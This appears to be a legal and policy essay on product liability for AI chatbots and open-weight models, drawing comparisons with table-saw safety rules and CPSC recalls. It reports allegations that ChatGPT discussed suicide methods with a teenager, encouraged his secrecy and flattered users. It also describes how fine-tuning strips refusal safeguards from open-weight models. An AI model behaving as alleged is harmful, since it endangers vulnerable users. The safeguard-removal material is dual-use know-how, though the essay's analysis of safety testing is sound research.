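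Google's cloud computing seems a weak basis for the claim against it. A company that rents out chips has no say in design choices such as whether a character stutters. Conway contrasted Google with a seat maker that had worked with a car company on the design of its seats. Another court had found that the seat maker did not substantially take part in integrating the seats into the car. But it is hard to see how Google's cloud service did more to shape the app than the seat maker did to shape the car.

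She also let Garcia sue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Google's internal research on LaMDA supported the claim that it knew. On substantial help, Conway distinguished Google's cloud service, which Google tailored to the startup, from Twitter's platform, which was open to anyone. The Supreme Court had held that Twitter did not substantially help terrorists by providing that platform. Goldman objects that Google had no chance to show what either company had fixed since the warnings.

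Goldman fears that developers could be strictly liable for whatever other companies build on their models, and that they would respond by not sharing them. Sayidali reads the order as a warning to suppliers that help customise a model for someone else's product. Her reading fits better when the model itself is sound, because a developer that stays out of the integration would then be safe from liability. But if the model is defective, a developer could be liable even if it played no part in the integration, including to users of an app it had never heard of.

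The case settled before a jury considered any of this. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, cites a filing on 7 January 2026 showing that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, including the founders. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes an agreement in principle that also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The earlier order remains one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, which other courts may follow or ignore.

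### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. His parents say that the model, GPT-4o, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a note.

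Saw makers argue in court that the user removed the guard, but the Raines allege that OpenAI itself removed ChatGPT's safeguards. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. According to the complaint, five days before GPT-4o came out, the company instructed the model to give suicidal users a space "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose, according to the complaint, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. The timing doesn't prove that the change caused the rise, since he may have turned to ChatGPT more as his condition worsened.

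The complaint uses both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, the Raines argue that nobody expects a homework helper to assist with a suicide or its safety features to weaken in ordinary use. Under the risk-utility test, they offer the old refusal rule as the safer design. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, *Barker* would put the burden of proof on OpenAI.

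OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

### The 2026 suits and the product question

Many similar suits followed. Tech Justice Law's *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and to flatter and agree with users, knowing that some would suffer depression or psychosis. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the mother of a young woman who died by suicide seeks court-ordered safeguards as well as damages. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* reports that the teenager's parents say GPT-4o gave him guidance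 on drugs that earlier versions sometimes refused to give. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff blames the chatbot for delaying his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a California court brought twelve of these cases together in a single proceeding in February 2026. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four more suits with other lawyers on 14 October and expects them to join that proceeding.

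No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but his ruling addressed whether the case overlapped too much with the state suits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), casts doubt on strict liability because courts have typically viewed software as a service. The European Union has settled the question by statute, but American judges must decide it case by case.

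Garcia's distinction between design and content fits the OpenAI suits less well than it fit the one against Character.AI. The Raines complain mainly about what ChatGPT wrote to their son. They can call the missing cut-off a design defect, like the missing reporting tool, but a jury can't tell when the cut-off should have worked without reading the conversations. A judge who applied the distinction strictly might let the claims about age checks and parental controls proceed but dismiss the claim that matters most to the Raines.

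### Claims about safety as deceptive marketing

State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty by suing over what OpenAI told the public. A design claim requires a product, a defect and an injury that the defect caused. In a deception claim, the state must show that the company misled consumers, and it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

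Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's web page about parental controls. It has four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraud and one of public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

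On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long passages of text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states' examples include OpenAI's age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app, and its pledge, which they say it broke, to devote more computing power to safety research. The second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

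A deception claim is easier to prove than a design claim, but winning one may do less to change the chatbot. A company that loses can comply by toning down its marketing and leaving the chatbot as it was, much as a saw maker can add a label instead of a brake. Florida's product liability counts address the design more directly, but they again raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product.

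The two kinds of claim can also overlap. In *Garcia*, Conway let the deceptive practices claim proceed because characters insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as therapists. Goldman thinks this was editorial content, not marketing. He may be right about a fictional queen, but a chatbot labelled "Psychologist" looks a lot like an advertisement for a service.

In November four advocacy groups brought a broader case under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and relies on incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

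### Causation and the user's own act

A person injured by a defective product still has to show that the defect caused the harm. Altman estimated in an interview that about 1,500 people a week talk about suicide with ChatGPT and then die. The Raines quote this as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. The estimate is weak evidence of causation, though, because with so many users, some people who were already suicidal will have talked to ChatGPT whatever it replied.

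The Raines therefore rely on their son's chat logs, and claim only that the design was a substantial factor in his death. That standard allows for other causes, so his earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, though they make it harder to show that he would have lived if ChatGPT had refused. The 100 referrals OpenAI cites also count against the Raines, but they are evidence that the system detected a crisis and continued the conversation.

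OpenAI can also argue that a suicide is the user's own act, as a saw maker argues when someone removes a guard. The argument is weaker here than in *Hood*, because Hood chose to ignore a clear warning about a saw, while the old refusal rule was there to protect people like a 16-year-old in a mental health crisis. OpenAI can hardly use a suicide to excuse the absence of a rule meant to prevent it.

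A crime by the user is further removed from the maker. OpenAI faces suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Much will depend on what the gunman typed and whether OpenAI's monitoring picked it up.

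Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that people would instead have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Negligence is hard to prove while nobody agrees on what reasonable AI safety practice is, but he thinks negligence suits can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

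His prediction seems right for liability without any defect, but the plaintiffs in *Raine* are asking for less than that. Since the risk-utility test is already close to negligence, in a pure negligence case the Raines would mainly lose the help with proof that they get under *Barker*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A chatbot's reply to a troubled teenager is seldom so plainly wrong, though the chat logs record it in full.

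### Safer designs and how to test them

The Raines want the court to order:

- age verification, with parental consent and controls for minors;
- refusals on suicide methods that users can't get around;
- automatic termination of conversations about suicide methods;
- reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warnings about psychological dependency;
- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

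There is good evidence that OpenAI could build the refusals and the cut-off. ChatGPT had refused self-harm requests before, and it still refused to reproduce copyrighted books. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and nothing stopped the conversations. But the same software gave his last photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of zero. A cut-off that checked each message separately would have missed the photograph, although one that took account of the earlier flags would have ended the conversations long before.

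False alarms are a bigger problem than the complaint acknowledges. According to the complaint, the software is up to 99.8 per cent accurate. Suppose it were that accurate at judging whether each user was in danger, and that 1,000 in a million were. It would find 998 of them and wrongly flag 1,998 of the other 999,000, so about two-thirds of its flags would be mistakes. That is acceptable if a mistake only interrupts a chat. Reporting a user to their parents is more intrusive and should probably require stronger evidence.

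It is also unclear whether ending the conversation is the best response to someone in danger. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users it is not human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line. That is closer to redirecting users than cutting them off, and the two might have different effects on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

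A court could compare designs by running them through the same set of long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own figures from a test of self-harm instructions, on which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent with single prompts but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns, which are closer to ordinary use.

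Such a test would show which design gives fewer dangerous replies, but not how many deaths that design would prevent. Table saw researchers could say how deep a cut must be to damage a nerve, but nobody has a comparable figure for harm from a conversation. The nearest evidence would be a comparison of what happened to users in crisis before and after OpenAI changed its rules in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI holds the chat records needed for that comparison, which is a good reason to make it carry the burden of proof, as *Barker* would.

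## Open-weight models and safeguards that users can remove

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so if a court ordered it to restore the old refusal rule, it could do so for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model could not, because people can change the copies they have downloaded. A design standard that tested only the published version would miss the changes that worry people most. To catch them, the standard would have to cover what the model can do after users alter it, which is a lot to ask of a developer.

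### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

A developer can put filters around a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or keep dangerous material out of its training data so that the model never learns it. Users can remove some of these safeguards much more easily than others.

A filter runs separately from the model, so someone with the weights can leave it out, much as a woodworker can take the blade guard off a table saw. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, still sees some use in publishing filters alongside the weights. According to its 2025 report *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into their products.

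A model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests is stored in its weights, so every downloaded copy starts out with it, but further training can remove it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested this on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI. After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as before on a test of difficult science questions. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, thousands of altered text models without their original safeguards are in circulation, and altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

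Researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards harder to undo, with limited success. According to the same paper, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one small update of the weights. Methods that resist longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Users can also remove safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a leading method of suppressing dangerous knowledge quickly stopped working in some protected models trained further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge notes could weaken the safeguards in the same way. Whether the user removed a safeguard deliberately could matter in a lawsuit. New York's highest court protected the maker whose customer cut a hole in a safety gate, but not the companies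 behind a shield that broke in ordinary farm work. A malicious user who trains away a model's refusals is like the customer who cut the gate, while a safeguard lost during normal fine-tuning is more like the broken shield. A developer could find that weakness by testing for it before release.

### The experiment with filtered training data

Refusal training mostly leaves the underlying ability in place, so a little further training can recover it. A model trained without the dangerous material would have to learn it from scratch.

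O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text. They trained one model on all of it. For the others, they removed documents on biology topics that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used harmless specialist knowledge that a weapon maker would also need, such as facts about virology.

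The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list drawn from about 24,000 specialist papers. More than 90 per cent of the documents passed. The rest could go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to determine which to discard. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, 8.4 per cent of the main training text. A milder version used the classifier on the last 50 billion tokens and discarded about half as much of that part.

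The standard test of what the models knew has four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but the researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868, and made a second test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the 868 questions, though suppressing the knowledge after training lowered scores slightly more.

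The filtered models held up best when the researchers tampered with them. They resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

### What filtering costs and where it fails

O'Brien and colleagues found no measurable loss from filtering on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But they chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so the filter also discarded plenty of harmless science. They warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways standard tests miss, and a biology teacher might notice gaps in its knowledge.

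The resistance they measured is also modest in absolute terms. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. An attacker who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. Suitable text for the attack may be harder to get than computing time. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to put together. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

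Filtering a model's training data fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers that non-experts would struggle to answer without the paper's abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that suppresses the topic prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both supplied the abstract and trained the models further. They point out that the model may add little, since a person who can find the right paper could read it unaided. This seems right for a single fact but is less convincing for a task that involves reading fifty papers and working out how they fit together, which is a large part of what people use these models for. Whether filtered models do worse than unfiltered ones at that kind of task is an open question.

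Filtering also works only for certain kinds of harm, such as those that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to prompt into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs examples of abuse in its training data to recognise it. Filtering would therefore do little about many of the complaints in the families' chatbot suits. The Raines complain partly that ChatGPT encouraged their son's secrecy, and removing a particular set of documents would not prevent that.

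OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that filtering out only part of the training data on a topic achieves very little. The company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such cut, and found that the two were about equally skilled in biology. Halving the data presumably left many copies of each important fact in the training text. *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove the topic entirely, but on small models that were weaker than others of their size, so it is still uncertain whether its result holds for the largest models.

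### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest test on a very large model came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by training its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises among the tasks it rewarded the model for solving. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

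Moonshot then measured the difference by testing whether a model could break into real software, including the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results below.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
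| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of its 57-point gain over Kimi K3, which was itself dangerous. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested Kimi K3 together, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the agencies judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it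 and gave it a way in.

The cuts probably achieved so much less than the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Kimi K3.1 Pro started from a model that had already learned a good deal about computer security, so Moonshot was only limiting further progress. Second, hacking is mostly programming. Fixing a flaw in the Linux kernel requires understanding the same code as exploiting it, and no filter can remove the ability to exploit flaws without affecting the ability to fix them.

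Moonshot seems to have kept most of the model's useful ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Only a comparison with the uncut version would show how much programming ability the cuts removed. The cuts have presumably also made the model less helpful to people looking for flaws in their own systems.

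Moonshot did not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It justified releasing a model that still solves 81 per cent of the tasks by saying that closed models already public for at least three months were stronger. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's test score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it.

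A relative standard compares each new model with those already available, so the baseline shifts with every release. The next developer can then cite that release to justify a slightly stronger model. A table saw judged this way would pass if it cut a finger no deeper than the saws already on sale.

### Testing for the worst case before release

Most developers who test an open-weight model before release check how often it refuses dangerous requests, which is like testing a saw with the guard on. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues instead tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared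 it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was weaker than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level, the point at which a model would give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

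This was a serious test. The rival models did not get the same extra training, so the comparison, if anything, exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI chose the imagined attacker, the comparisons and the threshold, and it wanted to release the model. The result can also become outdated. A saw that passes a blade test will perform about the same in ten years if its parts hold up, but an unchanged file of weights can become more dangerous as people find better ways to train it and better tools to connect it to.

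Few other developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems* looked at the reports accompanying ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025. Six mentioned removing unsafe training data, though some in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report included results from deliberate tampering. None described training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages, first to a small group and then to everyone. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a buyer or a court could not tell.

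### What governments ask of developers

In its 2025 guidance, the British institute identified filtering the training data and full-access audits as the two most important measures. In a full-access audit, testers get the model's weights and can measure the worst case after further training. The institute also suggests releasing a model in stages and keeping the weights of the riskiest models private, and it provides a checklist of questions for developers to answer about a release. The guidance is not binding, and its ratings are the best guesses of the institute's technical staff, but it is the closest thing to a published standard for open-weight releases.

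The United States has gone in the other direction. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the abilities of advanced models and called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to them before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that in early August the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

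The exemption makes some sense if open models are too weak to matter, but they are catching up with closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Review before release is also more valuable for an open-weight model, because its developer can't repair copies it no longer controls, while the provider of a hosted model can fix a problem the reviewers missed. By that reasoning, it would make more sense to exempt hosted models than open-weight ones.

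### The case for open weights and the case for limits

Open weights have large benefits, mainly for ordinary users. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending customer data to a provider, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, says companies are adopting these models for lower cost, data privacy and greater control, and complains that many ignore the risks.

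Open models can be much cheaper to use. In the British tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Open weights also allow more companies to compete and let outside researchers examine a model directly, without its maker's permission. For example, *Deep Ignorance* released its filtered models so that others could study how a lack of knowledge appears inside a model.

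The case for limits on open-weight models is that a release is permanent and copies may reach people the developer would never have served. Closed models usually reach a given ability four to seven months earlier, which gives defenders time to patch their systems. But the gap protects them only if they use it, and it doesn't help with harms that a patch can't fix.

The size of some open-weight models provides some protection for now. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the model would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent machines with enough memory, and smaller models run on ordinary devices.

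A policy that accepts both sets of arguments would limit the release of particular abilities and leave the rest alone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes openness wherever developers and governments can manage the risks, supported by evaluation, monitoring and safety standards. Monitoring is the weak part of this proposal, because developers lose most of their ability to monitor a model when they publish its weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build safer open models itself, because most of the capable ones now come from China. He is right that American rules have limited reach. The US International Trade Commission could stop Bosch's saws at the border, but downloads of foreign models are hard to block.

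### Why no probe test exists for a model

Open-weight models have no agreed test comparable to the rubber-probe test that the CPSC proposed for table saws. The CPSC based its limit on cut depth on research into which cuts need surgery, so a pass would have been evidence that a saw reduced serious injuries. Any laboratory could have repeated the test and got roughly the same result.

The nearest equivalent to the probe's fixed speed is the effort an attacker puts into changing the model. Researchers don't agree on how much effort to assume. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used perhaps $100 of computing, while Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget of millions of dollars. Testers also measure effort in different units, including steps, tokens, computing and money, which makes their results hard to compare.

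A regulator could still write a rough standard for one narrow subject. Testers would receive the weights, a fixed budget and a fixed collection of specialist text, train the model further, and then give it the 868 biology questions. Guessing gives 25 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. A model would fail if it scored above 28 per cent, a score that guessing would seldom produce. This would be a performance standard, since developers could filter their data or find a better method. It would also be affordable if filtering really takes less than 1 per cent of training costs.

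The hypothetical standard has two serious weaknesses. A score on biology questions measures what a model knows, but nobody has worked out how many points correspond to a real increase in the chance of an attack. A developer could also learn what the test covers and remove only that knowledge from the model. Saw makers could also design to the CPSC's test, but a saw that stopped for the test probe would generally stop for a finger too.

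Even a rough standard for hacking looks impractical, because a limit low enough to matter would rule out Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's model, and probably any open model that programs well. A regulator could instead require developers to publish the kind of comparison Moonshot made, with and without the dangerous material, and to repeat it after outside testers have trained the model further. The results would at least show buyers and courts how much a safeguard does before someone tries to remove it, and how much of that protection remains afterward.

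## Recalls of power tools and of AI models

Some hazards become apparent only after a product is sold. A standard for new units doesn't protect people who already own the product, and a lawsuit helps them only after they get hurt. US law therefore requires companies to report dangerous goods they have already sold, and often to repair them, replace them or refund the price. A recall works only if the maker can still reach the product or its owner. The provider of a hosted model can reach every user within hours, but the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy.

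### How a US recall works

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the CPSC when they get information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The CPSC's guidance for businesses defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the agency presumes the company knows whatever a diligent inquiry would have found.

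Whether a hazard is "substantial" depends on the pattern of the defect, the number of units sold and how badly they could hurt someone. A small risk can therefore qualify if millions of people own the product. After a hearing, the CPSC can order the company to notify the public and to repair, replace or refund the product. If the owner has had it for a year or more, the company can deduct an amount for use from the refund. Before 2008 the company chose among the three remedies, but the CPSC now chooses, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code show. The CPSC must weigh costs against benefits before adopting a safety standard, but it doesn't have to before ordering a recall.

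The agency rarely uses this power. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit for Congress, counted 1,000 active investigations of defective products between 2016 and 2019, of which 131 ended in a voluntary remedy. From 2010 to 2020 the CPSC brought only six cases to force a recall. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. Unless a court stops it, the company can keep selling the product in the meantime, so the CPSC has good reason to accept a weaker remedy that starts sooner.

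A company that knowingly fails to report can face a civil penalty. Since January 2022, the maximum has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The agency adjusts these maximums every five years, and the next adjustment was due on 1 December 2026.

Johnson Health Tech Trading's penalty came close to the cap in August 2026. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes treadmills that sped up, stopped or changed speed without warning. The CPSC charged that the company had received at least 874 reports of this between March 2018 and October 2022, including 71 of injuries. Johnson changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard, but it did not promptly tell the agency and did not recall the treadmills until October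 2022. Senator Welch's office's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) counts the settlement among the largest in the agency's history and argues that heavier penalties would make companies invest more in safety. The cap would matter little to a large AI company such as Google, whose licensing deal with Character Technologies was worth more than 150 times as much.

The CPSC has become much weaker. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* recounts how President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. Douglas Dziak resigned that August, after he and Peter Feldman had voted to hand nearly all the Commission's powers to the chairman. Feldman was then the only commissioner, and no court had ruled on whether this arrangement was lawful. The agency's 2026 budget request would fund 459 staff, down from about 545 in 2024. According to Consumer Reports'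 *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. It can still punish companies that hide defects, as the treadmill case shows, but it has fewer staff to find those defects.

### The radial arm saw recall

The motor and blade of a radial arm saw hang from an arm above the table, and the operator usually pulls them across the wood. The Emerson Tool Company of St. Louis made such saws for Sears, which sold them under its Craftsman brand. The saws came without a guard that covered the whole blade. Sears sold the 8-, 9- and 10-inch models from 1958 to 1992 and an 8¼-inch model from 1990 to 1995, for $100 to $700.

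The CPSC opened an investigation in late 1999 after noticing a pattern of injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radial Arm Saws Are Recalled*. On 14 November 2000, the CPSC and Emerson announced a recall of about 3.7 million Craftsman radial arm saws. (A CPSC video script gives 2.7 million, probably by mistake.) The agency and Emerson had received about 300 reports of injuries, including amputated fingers and hands. CPSC's *Craftsman® Radial Arm Saws Recalled by Emerson Tool* (2000) told owners to stop using the saws at once and call Emerson for a free repair kit with a complete blade guard. If a saw was too old to take the guard, Emerson would pay $100 for the return of its carriage, the part that travels along the arm with the blade.

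The recall covered machines sold as long as 42 years earlier. A new safety standard could not have covered them, but the CPSC could treat the missing guard as a defect and negotiate a remedy. The kit also improved the machine itself, unlike a warning sticker. However, it only helped if the owner heard about the recall, found the model number, made a phone call, fitted the guard and left it on.

The $100 offer took the saw out of use, since the machine can't cut without its carriage, but someone who still used a $700 saw had little reason to accept. The remedy changed in 2019, and the CPSC (2000) notice now offers only the $100 and not the guard. An owner who learns of the recall today must either give up the saw or keep using it unguarded.

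Emerson's costs also depended on how many owners responded. If owners had claimed $100 for each of the 3.7 million saws, it would have owed $370 million. Many of the saws must have been scrapped long before, but the arrangement still creates an awkward incentive, because a company pays less when its recall notice fails to reach owners.

### How many owners respond

The most quoted figure for recall response, 65 per cent, comes from the *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018). CPSC staff looked at 865 closed recalls from fiscal years 2014 to 2016 and calculated a "correction rate", the share of recalled units repaired, replaced or refunded. The figure includes units still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are easy to find. If a company recalled 100,000 saws and corrected all 40,000 that were still in warehouses and shops, an overall rate of 65 per cent would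 mean that only 25,000 of the 60,000 saws in people's homes, or 42 per cent, had been corrected.

Figures that focus on consumers are lower. A CPSC report to Congress on 32 recalls found that, on average, about a quarter of the people believed to be using a product contacted the company. The advocacy group Kids in Danger reviewed the reports on children's products recalled in 2022 and found that 22 per cent of the items had been returned, repaired or destroyed, according to WHIO-TV.

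These numbers understate how many people a recall protects, because some owners throw the product away without telling anyone. The GAO gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal, which nobody would bother to return. That explanation applies less to a saw worth several hundred dollars. The CPSC's report to Congress also mentions owners who decide the risk is low and keep using the product, sometimes with more care. Among saw owners, they probably outnumber those who throw the product away.

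Data on recalls are also poor. Companies are supposed to send the CPSC monthly progress reports during a recall, but a quarter of the companies the GAO examined had sent fewer than half of them. CPSC staff also check whether shops have taken recalled goods off the shelves, but the number of checks has little to do with how dangerous the product is. One recall of 1,807 units with two reported injuries got 20 checks, while a more hazardous recall of 217,633 units with 115 injuries got 15.

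Contacting owners directly works best, according to Williams, which is why the CPSC would like more buyers to register their products. Sears sold most of the radial arm saws before most people had email addresses. An AI provider that requires users to log in can contact each of them, and it can often fix the problem without any action from them.

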